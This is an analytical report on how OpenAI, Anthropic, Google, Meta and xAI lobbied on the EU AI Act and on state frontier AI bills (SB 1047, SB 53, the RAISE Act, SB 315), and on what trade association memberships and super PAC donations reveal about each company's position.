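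Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". She was talking about the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, which TIME called the final text although negotiations with the member states were still to come. The table shows that OpenAI also got most of what it asked for in the 2024 law. But Microsoft, Google and the US government had made similar arguments. American officials warned that putting risk-management duties on every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", in a paper reproduced in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). These documents don't show how much difference OpenAI's seven pages made.

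OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers and that the draft had changed a great deal since. A spokesperson said the company had supported a late addition to the Act, a separate category for "foundation models" with a shorter list of duties. Some such duties now apply. For example, OpenAI's *EU AI Act* says the company publishes summaries of its training data because the law requires it. OpenAI (2026) also presents itself as the first US developer to sign the EU's Code of Practice, while asking for continued "regulatory simplification".

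#### Was it inconsistent?

OpenAI released ChatGPT during the eight months between its paper and Altman's testimony. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. OpenAI's paper and Altman's testimony also dealt with different systems, since the paper argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", while Altman wanted licences for the most powerful systems. The two positions can be consistent, and by the time Altman testified OpenAI had a much stronger model, GPT-4.

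Altman's remarks in London that same month are better evidence against him, because they come from the same person and period as his call for licences. He told reporters that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, though he later said it had no plans to leave. But the reported remarks don't identify the duties he objected to, and a person can want licences for the strongest models and still dislike the Act. This evidence therefore doesn't show that OpenAI contradicted itself in Europe, although TIME was right that the company had lobbied for weaker rules.

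The Future of Life Institute also says that OpenAI tried to delay transparency requirements and limit its liability. OpenAI's paper contains neither request, and it recommends a transparency duty instead of high-risk status.

Google and Meta also wanted lighter duties on general-purpose models. According to the institute, Google argued that the rules should apply instead to companies that put a model to a particular use, and Meta sought exemptions for open-source models. Meta sent policymakers a 134-page document suggesting how to rewrite the Act, according to Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*. Neither company is known for a public request as specific as Altman's, so their lobbying shows weak support for the draft rather than inconsistency with their public positions.

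### The positions on SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's requirements as of June 2024. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The developer then had to assess the finished model and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an outside auditor before releasing it. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, not counting labour, the penalty could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

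| Developer | Public statements on risk and rules | Registered position | Letter or statement | Changes sought | Final stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023 | None at first; "oppose" in its letter | Letter of 21 August 2024 | None | Opposed |
| Google | Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk | Oppose unless amended | Letter to lawmakers | Closer alignment with federal policy | Opposed |
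| Meta | Nick Clegg, a senior executive, argued against focusing on "speculative future risks" | Concerns | Five-page letter, June 2024 | More flexible rules, aligned with federal policy | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Amodei asked for mandatory tests and audits in 2023 | Support if amended | Letters of 23 July and 21 August 2024 | Liability after a catastrophe instead of most enforcement before one | Thought the benefits probably exceeded the costs; did not ask Newsom to sign |
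| xAI | Elon Musk said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years | None on record | Post by Musk, August 2024 | None | Musk supported the bill; no company position on record |

Google's and Meta's registered positions on SB 1047 come from an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. These positions are weaker than "oppose", but they predate the summer's amendments. OpenAI kept quiet for months before publicly opposing the bill in mid-August, according to The Nation (2024).

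### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic's July letter was by far the most detailed. Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that Anthropic did not support the bill as written but did support its "safety core". He meant that developers should have safety plans, tell the truth about them and have an incentive to make them work. He wanted to change how the state would enforce these principles.

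Under the bill, California could sue a developer whose plan fell short even if nobody had been harmed. Dempsey objected that nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like. Under his alternative, every large developer would have to publish a plan but could decide what it contained. The state could penalise a developer for having no plan, failing to carry it out or lying about it. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

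Dempsey accepted that a developer should share liability when someone else uses its model to cause harm. He wrote that a court would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans because the maker has no realistic way to prevent them, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help. This was a significant concession, because the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed the bill partly over liability for what others did with a model.

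The weakness of Dempsey's proposal is that it relies on fear of a lawsuit after a disaster. A company can't pay more than it owns, and a catastrophe could easily cost more than that. The threat of liability also has little effect on a company that considers catastrophe unlikely. Dempsey saw this as a selling point, because sceptics "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril. But that choice would also put the public at risk.

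On 15 August the committee passed an amended bill. The amendments dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, a regulator that Dempsey had wanted removed, and made the quality of a safety plan relevant to liability. They also greatly reduced the state's power to act before harm occurred. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said he had addressed the "core concerns" of Anthropic and others, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

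The legislature did not make every change Anthropic had asked for. The attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before a catastrophe, and another state agency could set binding requirements for the auditors. Dempsey had promised support only if the legislature made every change, and had written that the company "may or may not" support the bill if it made fewer. So Anthropic broke no promise when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August without asking him to sign.

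Amodei's August letter was more favorable to SB 1047 than Dempsey's. He wrote that Anthropic's early worries about innovation had been "greatly reduced" and that he saw very little downside in requiring companies to adopt safety plans and be honest about them. A year later, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it criticized SB 1047 more harshly, writing that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the bill. Researchers who classify the August letter as plain support should take that later criticism into account.

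### The case against the bill

OpenAI mainly argued that frontier AI is a federal matter. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in the company's letter that chemical, biological and nuclear risks concern national security, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. Amodei agreed that the federal government might in theory handle such risks best, but feared that Congress wouldn't act in time. He also noted that California could build federal guidance into its own rules. Even Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that he took seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry".

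Wiener replied that Kwon "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly true. Kwon did object to giving enforcement to California's attorney general and a state board, and he warned that engineers and companies might leave, but he would have had much the same objections to any state law on the subject.

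Meta mainly complained that the bill's duties were too vague to obey. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He said that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests it required, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter from members of Congress who welcomed that month's amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

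The objection is fair, but it also applies to the companies' voluntary promises. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all committed to safety testing, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener points out. Nobody can tell whether they are keeping those promises without knowing what counts as a sufficient test. By August the bill also included "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases, though none had yet applied it to a frontier model.

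Governments routinely fine restaurants and factories for dangerous conditions before anyone gets hurt, so enforcement before harm is less unusual than Dempsey's letter might suggest. But they usually do so under detailed, well-tested rules, and Dempsey argued that AI had none. He might have been right to doubt that a regulator could judge a safety plan in 2024, but still wrong to want so little checking of the plan's contents.

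The most troublesome objection was the effect on open models, since it came from outside the big companies as well. Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI that the bill needed improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't take it back or control what people do with it. Sherman argued that liability for how others use a model would discourage open releases and leave the market with a handful of models, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Start-ups would suffer too, since many can't afford to train their own models, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains.

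Wiener and the legislature addressed only part of this criticism. Critics had feared that developers would have to build a kill switch into models that others had downloaded, so the privacy committee limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. In August the legislature exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model (adapting it with further training). That protected start-ups more than it protected Meta, which would still have had to worry about what others did with its models.

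### The reply from the bill's supporters

Supporters of SB 1047 thought the companies were fighting rules they had already accepted in principle. Wiener argued that the labs had agreed to such safety measures in their commitments to the White House and that his bill would make them "a matter of law". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee found that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". It called these assessments and a ban on the most dangerous releases the "bare minimum" Californians should expect.

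Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill after it passed. The signatures show that people with inside knowledge of the work thought the bill was workable, though they don't change any company's position.

Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters objecting to SB 1047 that said little about its protections for whistleblowers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Anthropic did address those protections, but wanted them narrower.

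Still, a company can agree to test its models voluntarily without wanting a law that requires it. It may, for example, be unwilling to let a state attorney general decide whether it tested them well enough. The White House commitments alone therefore can't show that a developer contradicted itself. Critics would also have to show that the developer had publicly called for binding rules, and only some had.

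### Who contradicted themselves?

OpenAI had made the boldest request, with Altman asking for an agency that could take away a developer's licence. Fifteen months later, the company opposed SB 1047, a milder bill that, according to the privacy committee, did not create a licensing regime at all. Altman and Kwon both spoke for the company on the same subject, and Altman's request had been specific.

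OpenAI's defence is that Altman was talking to the US Senate, so he presumably meant a federal agency. That answers the charge of outright contradiction, since a company can want federal licences and reject state rules. But the defence would be more convincing if OpenAI had still been asking for the licences. Kwon's letter listed three bills in Congress that the company had endorsed, which he said would support a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research tools and improve AI education. He didn't mention licensing. The fairer charge is that OpenAI called for a strict rule in 2023 and, by August 2024, was using the prospect of federal action to oppose a state bill without repeating that call. OpenAI used the federal argument again in 2025, when, according to the Future of Life Institute, it supported preemption of state AI laws. In 2026, however, it asked California to strengthen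 SB 53.

The charge of inconsistency is strongest against Anthropic's July letter. A year after Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory tests and audits, Dempsey asked California not to prescribe or enforce the contents of safety plans, except where a catastrophe was imminent. Dempsey cited Amodei's testimony only for its forecast of danger, not for its proposed remedy.

Dempsey gave a reason that could explain the change. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy but found "many ambiguities" the first time they applied it to a product launch. That is a respectable reason to become more cautious about writing such policies into law, but it would have been more candid to say that the company had changed its mind. By late August the gap had narrowed, because the bill that Amodei mildly favoured still required audits.

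There is too little evidence that Google lobbied against safety rules it says it wants. It clearly opposed the unamended bill, since it registered that position itself. But the 2023 statement that Hassabis signed doesn't commit anyone to a particular law, and he doesn't run Google's lobbying.

Meta's lobbying largely matched its public position. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, had played down the kind of danger SB 1047 addressed, and Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, then opposed the bill. Sherman wrote that Meta shared the goal of safe development with Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, but nearly every opponent of the bill claimed to share that goal.

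Musk passes all four tests in the other direction. He had long called for regulation, and while the fate of SB 1047 was still open, he wrote that California should "probably" pass it even though this would upset some people. There is too little evidence to call xAI consistent as well, since it apparently neither wrote a letter nor registered a position.

The Nation listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as members of TechNet, which opposed SB 1047 and later joined the request for a veto. OpenAI and Google had opposed the bill themselves, so their membership adds little information about their positions. Anthropic's membership complicates its record because its chief executive thought the bill was probably worth having.

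## Trade associations against SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315: what a membership shows

Google and Meta both wrote to California lawmakers about SB 1047 in their own names. Neither has a letter on record about SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, the three frontier AI laws that followed. Most of the visible opposition to those laws came from trade associations, so anyone rating the two companies on them has to decide how much membership in an association shows about a company's own position.

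A rater first needs to know who belonged to the association on the day it acted. Associations rarely name their members in letters, and the lists on their websites change. In its letter on SB 315, CCIA referred the governor to its members page, but a reader who follows the link a year later will see the members at that later date. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) did list its members, in a footnote to its letter against SB 53.

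| Bill | Association and position | Date | Developers that belonged | Evidence of membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | BSA: oppose | 21 August 2025 | OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere | Footnote to the letter |
| SB 53 | Chamber of Progress: oppose | On file by 11 September 2025 | Google | News report of 21 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | TechNet: oppose unless amended | 5–11 September 2025 | Google; probably OpenAI and Anthropic | Google had a council seat in April 2025; the other two were members in 2024 |
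| SB 53 | CCIA: oppose unless amended | 5–11 September 2025 | Google, Meta | Google's undated list; FLI's evidence sheet of July 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Joint letter from BSA, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and others: oppose | 12 May 2025 | Google, Meta; probably OpenAI | As above; BSA's list is three months younger than the letter |
| RAISE Act | AI Alliance Association: oppose | 10 June 2025 | Meta, IBM | News report on the letter |
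| RAISE Act | CCIA: veto | 17 June 2025 | Google, Meta | As above |
| RAISE Act | Tech:NYC: veto | June 2025 | Meta, a co-founder; Google has ties to it | FLI's evidence sheet of July 2025 |
| SB 315 | NetChoice: veto, or strike the audits | 2 June 2026 | Google | Google's undated list |
| SB 315 | CCIA: veto | 5 June 2026 | Google, Meta | Google's undated list; FLI's evidence sheet of 2026 |

### SB 53

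The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's last analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists nine organisations against it. Five opposed it outright and four opposed it unless amended. The summary on the opening pages names only five of the nine and leaves out BSA, the group that matters most for OpenAI.

The subject line of Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) includes the word "OPPOSE". BSA's policy director, Meghan Pensyl, wanted California to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the underlying models. She also warned that published safety protocols could give bad actors a roadmap, that there were no agreed standards for auditors, and that companies wouldn't know when the 15 days for reporting an incident began. A footnote lists 40 members, including OpenAI but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. The list has the same date as the opposition, so it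 shows that OpenAI was a member when BSA opposed SB 53.

Ten days earlier, OpenAI's Chris Lehane had asked Governor Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European frameworks in place of state rules. Pensyl made a related case for a single national law, and feared conflicts with the G7's international code of conduct. But she also criticized audits and definitions in SB 53, a bill that Lehane did not mention. Jason Kwon later denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill. That may be true of the company's own lobbying, but OpenAI belonged to an association that opposed it.

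Pensyl was writing about an earlier version of the bill. On 5 September the legislature dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some reportable incidents to those that had caused harm. The committee's staff wrote that these changes addressed opponents' concerns, and warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. BSA's "oppose" may therefore have been out of date when the staff recorded it.

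TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce responded to the new text in a joint letter, thanking Senator Wiener for the improvements and asking for more. They wanted developers to have 60 days to correct a violation before the state could fine them, less frequent reports on the risks of models used internally, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also wanted a clear statement that a developer isn't responsible for a model somebody else has substantially modified. One of their requests would have widened the bill. They objected to the revenue threshold because a small company, such as DeepSeek, could also build a dangerous model.

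A year earlier, when the same three groups asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, they said they would support a bill in 2025. The 2025 bill was much lighter, and they still didn't support it, though this time they asked for amendments rather than a veto. Their 2024 offer therefore looks only partly sincere.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. The company told the committee that the bill would turn existing good practice into law, and that without it competition might push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. California records show Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press. What Anthropic asked for before the endorsement is unknown, because Wiener's office didn't answer the newspaper's request for records and legislative officials refused to release them.

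Anthropic was probably a TechNet member at the time. The Nation had counted both Anthropic and OpenAI as members in 2024. TechNet's notices welcoming the two companies are undated, but their order in TechNet's *Member Announcements* places both before the appointment of a chair who was in office by April 2025. None of this proves that the companies were still members that September. If Anthropic was, it endorsed a bill that its own association was opposing the same week.

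Google's tie to TechNet was closer, since Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs and chief legal officer, was on TechNet's executive council in April 2025. Three weeks before the committee's analysis, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that Google also belonged to Chamber of Progress. Counting CCIA, Google had ties to three associations in the opposition but no position of its own on record.

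### The RAISE Act

Chamber of Progress, BSA, CCIA, NetChoice and five other signatories began the opposition to New York's bill on 12 May with a letter to legislative leaders, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They objected to yearly audits, testing before release, liability for misuse by third parties, and fines that rose with a developer's spending on computing power. They wrote that supporters hadn't shown that the bill's benefits would exceed its costs. They also asked why the bill exempted EmpireAI, a state-backed university project, if the models it covered were inherently dangerous.

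On 10 June, the AI Alliance's trade association predicted that the bill would act as "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York, because a developer can't control what others do with a downloaded model (AI Alliance, 2025). It also called computing power a poor measure of risk, since smaller models keep catching up with larger ones.

Sources list different backers for that letter. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* names IBM, Meta and Oracle as members of the association that wrote it. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* adds New York University, Cornell and other universities, but as members of the wider alliance, which ran advertisements against the bill from 23 November. Universities in the alliance need not pay for its lobbying arm, and even if they did, few people would conclude that Cornell opposes the RAISE Act.

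CCIA and NetChoice both asked Governor Hochul on 17 June to veto the RAISE Act. In *New York Senate Bill S6953B*, NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger (2025), also argued that making companies describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm compels speech and so raises First Amendment concerns. A court that accepted this argument could strike down much of SB 53 too, since that law also makes developers describe how they handle catastrophic risk. Probably no transparency law would satisfy someone who took this view. Legislators could, however, resolve CCIA's main complaint, which is liability for what others do with a model.

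Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, also urged a veto. After the bill was renegotiated, Tech:NYC (2025) called the new version "a positive step" on 19 December because it largely followed California's law. Among many other changes, the negotiations had cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A rater who counts the group's opposition against its members should also count its later approval, and note that the two positions concern very different versions of the bill.

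The developers said little. Anthropic had no official position, although its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill's breadth. OpenAI, Google and Meta didn't respond to a reporter's questions, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Of the 79 letters legislators received on the bill, 73 supported it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. At most six opposed it, so a few letters from trade associations made up much of the written opposition.

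### SB 315

CCIA and NetChoice wrote to Governor Pritzker within three days of each other, and both focused on the yearly audit. In nearly the same sentence, both groups claimed there was "no credible or standardized ecosystem" for such audits, then listed the same missing pieces in the same order: certification standards, licensing structures and oversight mechanisms. One group may have borrowed from the other, or both may have worked from someone else's draft. Either way, a rater shouldn't treat the two letters as independent evidence about Google, which is a member of both groups.

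Bos, who signed for NetChoice, added a footnote saying that the group's views don't necessarily represent those of its members. Hedger's letter on the RAISE Act had no such note. The disclaimer is honest, but it would be more useful if NetChoice said which members disagreed.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, so their memberships hardly matter here.

| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
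|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it before passage | No official position; Clark criticised it | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Asked California to accept other frameworks; no formal position before it became law | No response to a reporter | Endorsed it |
| Google | None on record | No response to a reporter | No immediate response to reporters |
| Meta | Favourable remark after passage | No response to a reporter | No immediate response to reporters |

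### Unequal charges

Raters have not been consistent in holding companies responsible for their trade associations' positions. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held Google and Meta responsible for CCIA's and Tech:NYC's opposition to the RAISE Act. It listed no such opposition under OpenAI, although BSA, which counts OpenAI as a member, had signed the joint letter. FLI's sheet doesn't mention BSA.

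In 2026, FLI counted TechNet's opposition to SB 53 against Google alone. Walker's seat on TechNet's council would be a good reason for that, but FLI doesn't give it, so readers can't tell whether FLI singled out Google deliberately or overlooked the other companies. OpenAI benefits most from the gaps, because the group FLI leaves out is the one that lists OpenAI as a member.

### Opinion and responsibility

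Attributing an association's lobbying to a member can mean that the member shares the association's opinion, or that it bears some responsibility for the lobbying whatever it thinks. People who argue about trade associations often confuse the two. A company that pays dues to a group it disagrees with still helps fund the group's letters, so a rater can hold it partly responsible without claiming to know its views.

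The case for holding members responsible for their association's lobbying is fairly strong. Their dues help pay the lobbyists, and they can find out what those lobbyists do. TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* promises every member a weekly report on the group's actions on priority issues, so a member with its own policy staff can't easily claim to have been surprised by a position on SB 53. A member that disagrees can object inside the association, say so publicly or leave.

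The argument about opinion is weaker but has some merit. TechNet describes what it advocates as "member-endorsed positions", and associations want lawmakers to believe that they speak for their industry. A developer that has called for regulation would also look bad asking for a veto, but an association can ask on its behalf without naming it. Three large developers may have stayed silent on the RAISE Act because they were using associations in this way, but they may also have had no settled view or not thought a reporter's question worth answering.

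However, TechNet's state team worked on 808 bills in 2025, more than 15 a week. No member can have studied them all, and most members had no stake in most of them. TechNet's members include Nasdaq, the online marketplace Etsy and the pet-sitting marketplace Rover, which presumably joined for reasons other than catastrophic risk from AI.

BSA's membership list raises the same doubt. Most of its 40 members sell business software and have never trained a model large enough for SB 53 to cover. OpenAI and Microsoft could have driven BSA's position, since they had the most at stake, or it could have come from members that build products on other companies' models. Pensyl's letter fits both explanations, though she wrote that business customers have far better safeguards than individual users and that regulators should take this into account, which sounds more like the concern of the second group.

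Developers also have reasons to belong to trade associations that are unrelated to safety bills. In March 2026, CCIA, BSA, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association wrote to the White House about its dispute with Anthropic. They warned that labelling an American company a supply chain risk would have unintended consequences (CCIA, 2026). A developer could value that kind of help and tolerate the same groups' letters about audits.

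### How associations reach a position

Political scientists and economists have long studied why companies join trade associations and whose views prevail in them, though mostly outside AI. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a company benefits from successful lobbying whether or not it has paid for it, so large associations have to attract members with services that outsiders can't get. TechNet's services fit this theory well. They include legislative updates, an annual trip to meet members of Congress, conferences with state legislators and help with political fundraising events. If Olson was right, some members join for access and information rather than for the group's position on a particular bill.

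Olson also thought that in small groups the largest members bear a disproportionate share of the cost. They have the most reason to steer the group, and the most power to do so because their departure would hurt it. This is a reason to find out which members pay the most as well as who belongs.

Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) gives more support to attributing an association's positions to its members. Smith used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify issues on which American business was united, reasoning that the Chamber avoids issues that divide its members. On that view, an association's letter is a fair guide to what most of its members think, or at least to positions few of them object to.

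Cathie Jo Martin's *Stuck in Neutral* (2000), a study of employers and social policy, found that broad business groups tried hard not to offend any member, so a minority with strong objections could stop them from backing reforms that many large employers wanted. The Chamber, for example, accepted in 1993 that employers should have to help pay for their workers' health insurance, but withdrew its support the next year after protests from members and from Republicans in Congress.

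Smith and Martin agree that members' objections hold an association back, and this makes it easier for the association to oppose a bill than to support one. If a safety bill angers a few members and leaves the rest indifferent, the association can send a letter against it with little objection from members, but the angry members would have to give way before it could endorse the bill. An endorsement of a strict safety bill by TechNet or CCIA would therefore reveal much more about their members than another veto request does.

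Direct comparisons of an association's positions with its members' are rarer. In 2016 a group of senators led by Sheldon Whitehouse, a persistent critic of the Chamber, compared its lobbying on tobacco and climate with the policies of the companies on its board. About half of the companies had policies at odds with that lobbying, and none explicitly defended it when the senators asked. A company has little to gain from telling hostile senators that it supports tobacco lobbying, so the replies may exaggerate the disagreement. Still, the comparison suggests that even board members may disagree with some of what an association's staff do.

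### Members that left

Apple resigned from the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2009 because the Chamber opposed federal limits on greenhouse gases. Catherine Novelli, Apple's head of government affairs, wrote that Apple supported such limits and was frustrated to be at odds with the Chamber. Nike gave up its seat on the Chamber's board but remained a member, saying it could argue its case better from inside.

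In early September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members included Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic, asked Congress in a letter to remove three bills on chip exports from the annual defence bill. Anthropic supported all three and quit the association within about a week, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An ITI spokesperson called the letter the "broad consensus position" of the membership and said its members were "aligned". But the spokesperson was explaining why a member had left over the letter, so an association can evidently claim a broad consensus for a position that one of its members opposes.

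These departures show that a company can leave when an issue matters enough to it. They also make it slightly more likely that the remaining members agree with the association, because those who disagree most strongly are the most likely to leave. But leaving means giving up the association's other benefits, so a company may stay despite disagreeing. Anthropic left ITI over chips, but there is no record of it leaving TechNet over SB 53. Perhaps it cared more about chips, or could accept a position that asked for amendments rather than a veto.

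### How far a membership should move an estimate

A calculation can make the strength of this evidence easier to judge, though its probabilities are invented because nobody has measured them. Suppose a developer has said nothing about a bill, and a rater initially puts the chance that the developer opposes it at 50%. The developer's trade association then opposes the bill.

The rater needs two more numbers. One is the chance that the association would oppose the bill if this member did, say 0.9. The other is the chance that it would oppose the bill even if this member did not, say 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

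(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%.

The letter moves the estimate by only ten points, because the association would probably have opposed the bill anyway. The association is less likely to go against the wishes of a founder or board member, which has more influence. If the second number falls to 0.3 for such a member, the estimate rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 75%.

| Developer's position in the association | Chance the association opposes if the developer does | Chance if the developer does not | Estimate that the developer opposes |
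|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Founder or board member | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Any member of an association that opposes every such bill | 1 | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, the estimate doesn't change. If the association would oppose every bill of this kind whatever the developer thought, its opposition is no evidence of the developer's view. CCIA may be close to this case. It asked for vetoes of SB 1047, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it.

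But a record of four out of four doesn't prove that CCIA ignores its members, since the influential ones may have disliked all four bills. To estimate the second number, researchers need cases where they know a member did not oppose the bill. TechNet and Anthropic on SB 53 is probably one such case, and TechNet opposed the bill anyway, but one case is far too few for an estimate.

A rater's estimate depends as much on the starting probability as on the membership. Google registered its opposition to SB 1047 under its own name, so a rater might reasonably start with a 70% chance that it opposes the next bill. An ordinary trade association membership would then raise the estimate to 78%, most of which would still be based on Google's own action.

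Researchers can add more evidence in the same way. Suppose an opponent of the bill would avoid a reporter's question 80% of the time and any other company 50% of the time. If a company avoids the question, the probability that it opposes the bill rises from 60% to 71% for an ordinary member and from 75% to 83% for a board member. A public endorsement would change the estimate far more. If an opponent would endorse the bill 2% of the time and any other company 30% of the time, an endorsement lowers the probability for an ordinary member from 60% to 9%.

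A second association's letter would raise the estimate for an ordinary member of both groups from 60% to 69%, but only if the two groups had decided independently. The shared wording in the letters on SB 315 makes that doubtful. If one group simply followed the other, the estimate should stay at 60%.

The evidence so far concerns a company's opinions. Judging its responsibility for an association's lobbying requires a different measure, closer to InfluenceMap's relationship score. The most useful missing figure is how much each company pays the association, which Google's list of memberships doesn't include. A company that supplies a fifth of an association's budget has paid for more of its lobbying than one that supplies a thousandth, and probably has more say in it too.

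### The four developers

The inference is strongest for Google. It had a seat on TechNet's council, belonged to several of the groups that opposed the three bills, and has not publicly contradicted any of these groups on those bills. It also opposed SB 1047 directly. For SB 315, a rater could fairly record that Google "probably opposed the audits", as long as the entry is marked as an inference. The entry shouldn't go further, because CCIA and NetChoice objected in their letters to the audits, not to the duty to publish a safety framework.

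The content of the letters helps in judging Meta's position. The AI Alliance attacked the RAISE Act for making developers of open models answer for other people's misuse, and Meta had made much the same argument against SB 1047 in its own name. Meta also co-founded Tech:NYC, so it probably opposed the original RAISE Act. Its position on SB 53 is less clear, because its spokesperson called the bill a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it.

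OpenAI's record differs from bill to bill. On SB 53, BSA's opposition adds some evidence to Lehane's letter, which already showed that OpenAI wanted a way around state rules. On the RAISE Act, the only evidence is OpenAI's probable membership in BSA and a reporter's unanswered question, which isn't enough to label its position firmly. On SB 315, OpenAI's endorsement is stronger evidence of its position than anything an association did.

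Anthropic is known to have belonged to only one group that opposed any of the three bills, TechNet. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so TechNet's position can't be taken as Anthropic's. A rater can learn more about Anthropic from Clark's own criticism of the RAISE Act than from any membership. But if Anthropic was still paying TechNet in September 2025, it was helping to fund lobbying against a bill it had just endorsed. It has not said publicly whether it objected to that lobbying.

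## Political money and the Illinois liability bill

OpenAI presented raters with two problems in 2026. An executive's private gift to a political group is harder to judge than trade association dues, because the company itself doesn't pay for the gift. A company that changes its position is also hard to rate, because its score depends on which date the raters pick.

### Leading the Future

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025, with $100 million in backing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that it would back AI-friendly politicians in both parties and share the pro-industry stance of David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, pledged $50 million, according to the Brennan Center. Brockman and his wife, Anna, pledged another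 $50 million, though they had never given to politics on a similar scale.

By October 2026 the Brockmans had given $25 million, half of their pledge, and Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm had given $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put the total raised at more than $125 million, so the Brockmans supplied at most a fifth of it.

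Leading the Future (2025) said in a statement on its first advertisements that it supported candidates who would advance a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework". It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". According to FLI, these include safety testing before release and liability requirements. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, uses advertisements to ask Congress for one national standard in place of separate state rules.

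These aims are too vague for the group's spending to contradict them. Its actions are more informative, especially the $8 million it spent to help defeat Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress.

### Does Brockman's gift count against OpenAI?

Journalists sometimes treat Leading the Future's money as OpenAI's. When several candidates backed by the group won their primaries in March 2026, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). OpenAI replied to such claims on 1 June. It said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and had no employee-funded political committee. It also said that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations".

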